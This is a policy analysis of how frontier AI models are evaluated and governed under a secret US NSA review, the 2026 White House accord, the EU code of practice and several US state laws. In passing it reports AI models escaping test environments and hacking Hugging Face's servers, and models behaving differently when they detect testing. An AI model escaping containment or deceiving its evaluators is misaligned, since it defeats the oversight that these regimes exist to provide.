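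Seven pages leave little room for detailed testing rules, although the classified benchmark may contain more. The emails begin on 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework meant to govern the process.

The government's legal position also appears to have shifted. One of its grounds for withholding the framework was Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, but in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since then, or may consider parts of it classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

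### Living with a test nobody can read

A company inside the scheme can read the framework, but officials share the benchmark's assessments only "as appropriate". The company can therefore ask whether its model is covered, but it cannot predict or check the answer. The order provides no way to appeal if the company thinks the NSA has made a mistake, and under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

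Companies outside the scheme know even less. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry could not find out which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. A small company planning a launch would struggle to decide whether to allow a month for a federal review.

Under these arrangements, a rule's precision depends on who can read it, whereas Abbott and colleagues treat precision as a property of the rule itself. The NSA's threshold may be exact, but a developer that can't see it gets no more guidance than it would from a vague promise to test thoroughly.

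The main loss is that the public can infer very little from a completed review. If a company announced that its model had been through the federal process, customers could not tell whether the agencies had spent a month attacking the model or an afternoon looking at its test scores, or whether the company had ignored their objections. Independent testers can't copy the review's good methods or criticise its bad ones. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

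There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A benchmark for advanced hacking has to contain difficult attacks, and publishing them could help real attackers. Developers could also train their models on the published questions, or train the models to score just below the threshold. If the names of trusted partners were public, thieves and foreign intelligence services would know where to look for an unreleased model. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

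These arguments for secrecy are convincing for the test questions, plausible for the partners' names, and much weaker for the procedure. An examination board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus and explains how to appeal. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access. It says it isn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Some of the pressure to publish has come from groups friendly to the administration's aims. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts on AI before asking the president to release the framework.

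### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, nobody outside the process has the information and expertise to notice. An agency that designed a test also has some reason to defend it.

Many regulators both write rules and apply them, and this can work well. But they usually publish the rules, invite comments and have to defend their decisions in court. The NSA faces none of these checks here, so giving it both roles is more worrying than giving them to an ordinary regulator.

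The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

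This would help catch technical mistakes without exposing the benchmark. It would do less to make the assessment independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that relies on the department for much of its work may be slow to tell one of the department's agencies that its test is poor. The proposal on trusted partners is easier to accept, because saying that hospitals and electricity companies qualify, for example, would reveal very little to an enemy.

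### How voluntary is the scheme?

A developer can legally refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, participation will probably be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

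Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 came back first for a limited set of trusted partners, whose names and selection criteria remain secret. This is a plaintiff's account, but the Congressional Research Service, which works for both parties in Congress, also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access.

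The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added its new classifier and made its promises, but that decision settled only Anthropic's case. Other developers still have no published level of resistance to aim for.

The order's ban on mandatory licensing would not have prevented any of this, because it only stops officials from treating section 3 as giving them a licensing power. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department can restrict a model through export law while the review framework remains voluntary.

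After this episode, every developer knows that the government can get a leading model taken offline within hours, and would have to weigh that before turning down an invitation to a review. The episode is not evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing a review, because the framework did not exist yet and so Anthropic had not refused it.

Other companies cooperated that summer. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Protect Democracy also alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government. Fear of export controls may have influenced both companies, but they also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as winning government customers and finding flaws before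 launch. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has refused, because the government has not disclosed which companies take part.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the later documents list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

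1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
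4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more kinds of risk than the executive order's benchmark, and it applies during training as well as after release. But its four layers mostly specify who checks whom, and they include no capability threshold or test result that should stop a release. A company could discover that its model was dangerous, report this to its board and launch the model anyway without clearly breaking the accord.

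There is no penalty for breaking it either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

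The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, follows up on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, however.

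### Dates, but whose standards?

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Layer of the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place | When the controls must be fully working |
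| Internal team | Form it | – | How independent it must be |
| External auditor | Hire one | – | Who qualifies; when the first audit must be finished |
| Board committee | – | Aim to meet and review compliance | What it must do about a failure |

The accord's deadlines make compliance easier to check. By early January, journalists and investors can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have visibly missed a deadline. It would be much harder to accuse a company of having inadequate controls, because the accord doesn't define adequate controls.

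The companies will supply that definition. Each must adopt its own minimum standards, and the accord says they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. The Forum's membership only partly matches the list of signatories. Its six members include Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, but not Nvidia or SpaceX, which did.

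Another problem is that the companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on a fee and a scope of work without knowing what it will be checking. The board committees have a similar problem, since they are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. An auditor with enough standing could use this timing to insist on a say in the standards before taking the job, but one that badly wanted the contract would be more likely to accept whatever the company wrote.

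The government could still take a larger role. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Officials drafting them would probably start with the standards already in use, so the minimum each company writes for itself this winter could influence what the law later requires of everyone.

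## How does the EU define adequate evaluation, and how binding is its definition?

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies to test the most capable models, whereas the companies that signed the White House accord can write their own minimum standards. The European Commission can fine a company that neglects this duty. Companies must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing (Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models (activeMind.legal's *Article 55*).

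Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, before anyone had agreed on standardised protocols for testing dangerous capabilities. Most of the detail on evaluation therefore comes from a voluntary code of practice that independent experts finished in July 2025.

### Which models Article 55 covers

The duty applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways for a model to get this status. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equally capable. A company can calculate its own training compute, so it can usually predict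 its model's status. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the company must then notify the Commission.

The Act covers only models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept a powerful model entirely for its own researchers could therefore argue that it had no duty to test it. Once the company sells the model, however, it must assess risks that may stem from the model's "development" as well as its use. In 2026, lawyers disagreed about how far back that duty goes.

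Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

### From the first test to the launch

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Suppose a company that has signed the code is developing a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

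The company first needs a safety framework that explains how much risk it will accept. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so it needs a cyber tier in the framework it gives the AI Office, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or democratic processes.

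During development, staff run quick tests at trigger points the company has chosen, such as a certain amount of training compute. Evaluations don't have to meet the code's full standards until the company prepares to put the model on the market. The results must then be accurate for the test setting, a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it, and reproducible. The second requirement is difficult to meet if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing. The code requires techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, but this only partly addresses the problem because some of the techniques needed don't exist yet.

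The company must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. At a minimum, testers must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model and give it the kinds of tools it would have in ordinary use. If the company expects skilled criminals to use its model for hacking, an afternoon of prompting would clearly fall short. But the company itself writes the scenarios that determine which attackers are relevant.

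A signatory's security must protect the model's weights from theft by, among others, a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The drafters gave no comparable description of the people who might misuse the model, though one would have made the elicitation rule much easier to enforce.

The code also covers testers' qualifications, resources and time. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Testers should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is realistic for serious work, since UK AISI's full expert red-teaming took several weeks. Because the period is only an example, a company could defend a shorter one.

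The company then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that attackers might get around. It may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must improve the safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict it or keep it off the market.

| Open point | What the code requires | What the company still decides |
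|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test for | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies | Which other risks are systemic |
| When to test | Lighter tests throughout the model's life; a full assessment before it goes on the market | The trigger points for lighter tests |
| How hard to elicit | State-of-the-art methods that match relevant attackers and expected use | Which attackers are relevant |
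| Who tests | Qualified staff and independent outsiders, with two exceptions | Which outsiders to appoint |
| What result stops a release | Any result that makes the risks unacceptable under the company's criteria | The criteria, which it must justify |

### Outside evaluators

The code normally requires outside testing, which companies can treat as optional under the Seoul commitments. Outside testers, like the company's own, must have adequate access, information, time and other resources. Outsiders count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A strict reading could exclude an auditor that gets most of its income from one developer, but the code sets no percentage threshold.

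A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to an older one, or if it fails to find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could make the work unattractive and then report that nobody suitable had applied. However, it would have to justify the exception to the AI Office, which could question the evaluators who declined the work.

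After launch, the company must also give an adequate number of outsiders free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. The company can't retaliate against them for what they publish if they follow the rules on matters such as user data, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to veto one of METR's reviews, although METR's staff had read confidential documents as well as using test results.

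### When a model is "similarly safe"

The code lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model", so that a cheaper, weaker version of an existing model doesn't need another month of testing. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full assessment, with its report already submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

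The new model then qualifies, one risk at a time, if three conditions hold. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The two models must also have no other known difference that would make the new one materially more dangerous.

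The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar comparison, but it could miss a large gain that builds up through many small ones. The code mostly avoids this problem because, on its natural reading, a model excused from parts of the assessment can't serve as the reference for the next one. A company therefore has to compare each new model with one that went through the whole process.

The code is less strict about older models. A model released before the code can serve as a reference even if its developer tested it lightly, unless the company has reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. This matters less with each new generation. Frontier models can now do far more than anything on sale in mid-2025, so developers can't claim the exemption by comparing them with those older models.

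### What the AI Office sees, and when

The company explains its decision in a model report. It must give detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and include any available reports from outside evaluators.

For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use the samples to check some of the testers' work. For instance, they might notice that a model failed a hacking task because of a software bug, in which case the low score would not be evidence of safety.

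The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The company can submit it as late as the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly provides an interim version with the main reasons. The EU therefore does not approve frontier models in advance. The company decides whether to launch, and the AI Office can challenge that decision afterwards.

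The company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier reasoning, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

### Law, code, guidelines and standards

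Only the Act binds every company with a covered model. The code explains one way to comply with the Act, and its drafters acknowledged that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the Commission could accept that a company had followed every measure in the code and still find that it had broken Article 55.

The Commission also publishes guidelines on these duties. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them risks enforcement action. They also affect how signatories must read the code, because signatories agree to interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance and the code's purpose of reducing systemic risk. This makes it harder to defend merely technical compliance, such as assuming an implausibly weak attacker to reduce elicitation work.

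Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would have more legal force than the code. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must start by assuming that it meets the duties the standard covers. The Act lets companies rely on the code to demonstrate compliance but reserves this presumption for harmonised standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstated the code's effect when it described signing the code as giving the presumption. No harmonised standard for Article 55 exists yet, and one is unlikely to appear soon because standards bodies are slow to build consensus.

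The Commission accepts in its FAQ that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A dispute could reach the EU's courts if a company challenged a fine, or if a national court referred a question about what Article 55 means. The Court has not yet ruled on the testing duty, and until it does, companies have to plan around the Commission's reading.

### What signing gives a company, and what Meta must show

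Companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories know what officials will look for, and officials can focus on whether they have followed the code. In exchange, signatories accept detailed commitments that aren't in the Act.

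Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk, so the company has to show that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares a company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that companies that haven't signed may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

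In practice, the code influences what Meta has to show. If Meta gave its testers five days instead of 20, it would not be breaking a promise, but the AI Office could ask why five days were enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in a recent commentary, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its chapters "another way".

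The Act also allows the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The Commission does not appear to have done this. In August 2025 it assessed the code as adequate, a separate step that allows signatories to rely on it. In December 2026 Mätzler still described signing the code as one of two options.

People outside government use the code as a benchmark too. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies, with the code's requirements. Its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers outside evaluations, and its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers elicitation. A company that never signed the code can therefore still get a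 bad mark for falling short of it.

### The Commission's powers

Article 55 was law for a year before the Commission could enforce it. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a company is complying | Requests to more than 30 companies |
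| Evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | None |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate; safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern | None |
| Fine the company | For breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access | None |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. It might still risk a fine that large if a few months' lead over its rivals seemed worth more, but a recall would be harder to treat as a business expense.

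The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, did not postpone these powers. It delayed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028 (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). Those rules cover uses of AI such as screening job applicants and are separate from the duty to test the most capable models.

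The Commission may struggle to use its powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to read model reports and question weak arguments. Repeating a month of expert testing for several companies at once would be much harder, although the Commission can appoint outside experts.

### What the Commission has done so far

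The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent the requests to more than 30 companies (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, so probably well under 30 companies had to answer questions about testing.

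On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

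Those incidents were the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests that summer. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that both companies had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

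Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. A company could argue that a model being tested before release is still in development and therefore outside the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and that its own guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that later went on sale than for one that was never released. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which weakens the case for reading the Act narrowly.

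The answers to these requests could matter more than the requests, because the Commission can evaluate a company's model if its answers are also insufficient. Such an evaluation would be the first time EU officials used their legal powers to test a frontier model against the company's wishes.

### Access to Mythos

So far, EU officials have gained access to the strongest models by negotiation. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the EU access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, rather than for the AI Office. A US export order then cut ENISA off, though some early users, including Cisco, kept access to a preview version (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

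Even after the US government lifted its controls, ENISA had to wait until September for access to the model, three months after selected partners got it (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). Anthropic did not give the agency access to the newer version, Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and said that ENISA was testing Mythos and had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). This testing can teach ENISA a lot about the attacks Europe should prepare for. But it is not a formal evaluation of whether Anthropic has met Article 55, and Anthropic could decide which version ENISA saw. By then, the Commission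 had been able to demand access for its own evaluation for more than five weeks, and there is no sign that it used this power.

### Did the industry write its own rules?

Virkkunen welcomed the finished code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Critics of the industry could reasonably take this as an admission that the code was written to suit the companies, because a regulator's rules are supposed to serve the public even when companies object.

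Successive drafts became less demanding in some respects. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included key performance indicators, which would have given officials more specific ways to check whether a company had met each commitment. The drafters removed them from the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect them in the final code. The Decoder reported that the first draft had also named the AI Office as a possible tester before deployment. The final text leaves companies to appoint outside evaluators themselves.

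Companies did not get everything they wanted. Some in the industry opposed six-monthly reporting and broad access for outside evaluators, but the final code kept a version of both, and Meta rejected the code as too strict. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code, as they explained in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. They may have dropped the performance indicators because fixed measures go out of date quickly, the same reason Anthropic gave for removing numbers from its policy. The drafts show that companies gained discretion, but not whether lobbying caused this.

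Soon after publication, CSET called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The chapter is also more precise than any American federal arrangement or the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. An official can check whether outsiders tested a model, how long they had and whether the report included five random samples, while no one outside the American scheme can check any of this for an NSA review.

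The objection about industry influence is strongest on the question of how much risk is acceptable. A company could follow the code's procedure carefully and still set a risk tier so high that no model it planned to build would reach it. The code does require the company to justify that tier, and the AI Office can reject the justification, a check that voluntary frameworks lack. But the AI Office has not yet publicly rejected one, so companies don't know how much risk it would tolerate.

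## What do California, New York and Illinois require, and who reads their terms?

Three American states also require safety frameworks by law, though they leave far more of the content to developers than the EU's code does. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first and has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws specifies how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, or which result should stop a release.

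### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties that matter for testing apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

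Companies can easily check both numbers, but neither measures danger. A developer that reached the frontier with less computing power would escape the law, and California officials, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate such a model for regulation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

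The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. If human hackers used a model to shut down a power grid and supervised the model throughout, the attack would probably fall outside the cyber category. The list does not include harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the EU code has to consider.

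### What a developer must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten topics. Several directly concern testing: how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, how it responds to the results and reviews them before a release or extensive internal use, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The other topics include security for model weights, incident response and the risks of using a model internally.

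The company must also publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new model. Every frontier developer has to give basic information, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. Because the report can appear on launch day, the public may have no chance to object before the release.

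A model that a company uses only internally does not trigger a report. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

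### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but it does not directly order anyone to test a model. A developer that promises a test in its framework breaks the law by skipping it. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the state has raised the obligation attached to these documents and left their precision to the companies.

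If a large developer's framework sets a deadline for a round of evaluations and its staff finish three days late, as Anthropic's once did, the Attorney General could now seek a penalty. It would probably be small, because the amount depends on how severe the violation is. If the framework instead promised outside testing "where appropriate", the Attorney General would first have to show that outside testing had been appropriate.

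The developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. This makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly, but a company can still weaken one openly, as Anthropic did in February. Read literally, the rule would also let a company release a model under a revised framework before publishing that framework.

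Companies may also have more than one document. OpenAI, for example, has published an account of its legal duties separate from its Preparedness Framework. The duty to comply applies most clearly to the document a company publishes as its framework under the law, so a promise that appears only in a better-known policy may be harder to enforce.

### The floor in the text

The state does set some minimum requirements. For instance, a framework that omitted capability thresholds would not cover the ten topics, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty against the developer for failing to publish a compliant document.

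One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute names no standard, and a developer could argue it complied by considering one and explaining why it was unsuitable. But the clause could give work by ISO, NIST or the Frontier Model Forum some legal weight. If the industry agreed on a minimum amount of elicitation, a developer whose framework ignored the agreement would have trouble claiming it had addressed the topic.

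The ban on misleading statements applies whatever a developer's framework promises. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that advertised "extensive" red-teaming after one afternoon of prompting could therefore violate the ban even if its framework set no minimum for red-teaming.

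The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company might announce that its model cannot help build a weapon, and outsiders might then show that it can. To decide whether the announcement was reasonable, a court would probably have to ask how hard the company's testers had tried. This is the most likely way for a judge to rule on what counts as adequate testing, which the legislature never defined.

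The introductory findings of California's SB 53 state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but none of its operative sections requires them to take it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore overstates the law when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader and more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists audits among the parts of that bill that SB 53 left out. SB 53 itself became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

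### Who can enforce it

Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which apply only to large developers and reach at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company skipped the same promised test before five releases, a court would have to decide whether it had broken the law once or five times. The law also gives officials no power to delay a launch or recall a model.

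This makes the Attorney General the most important outside reader of a developer's framework. A court has the final say on what the statute and the framework require, but it can rule on a penalty only if the Attorney General brings a case, and until then the developer's own reading stands.

An Attorney General will often depend on a company's employees to learn whether it ran its tests. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees can sue over retaliation. If they show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

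### Three similar laws

New York and Illinois copied most of this. Their laws use the same computing and revenue cut-offs, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics. The differences are in the deadlines, the penalties and who gets to check the company's work:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
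| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
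| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Agency rules | Only to accept equivalent federal incident reporting | A new office can make rules to implement the law | No general rulemaking power |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three laws have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in common. The similarity is striking because American states have enacted about 150 AI laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). That paper says the three states probably coordinated on purpose.

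According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the three states' laws create a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A large developer could hardly avoid them, and it can probably write one framework for all three if it is detailed enough for New York. But the states have standardised only the list of topics, so two companies could both comply while testing their models very differently.

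### New York's rulemaking office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, aligned the law with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill required a third-party review of the developer's safety plan. The final law does not.

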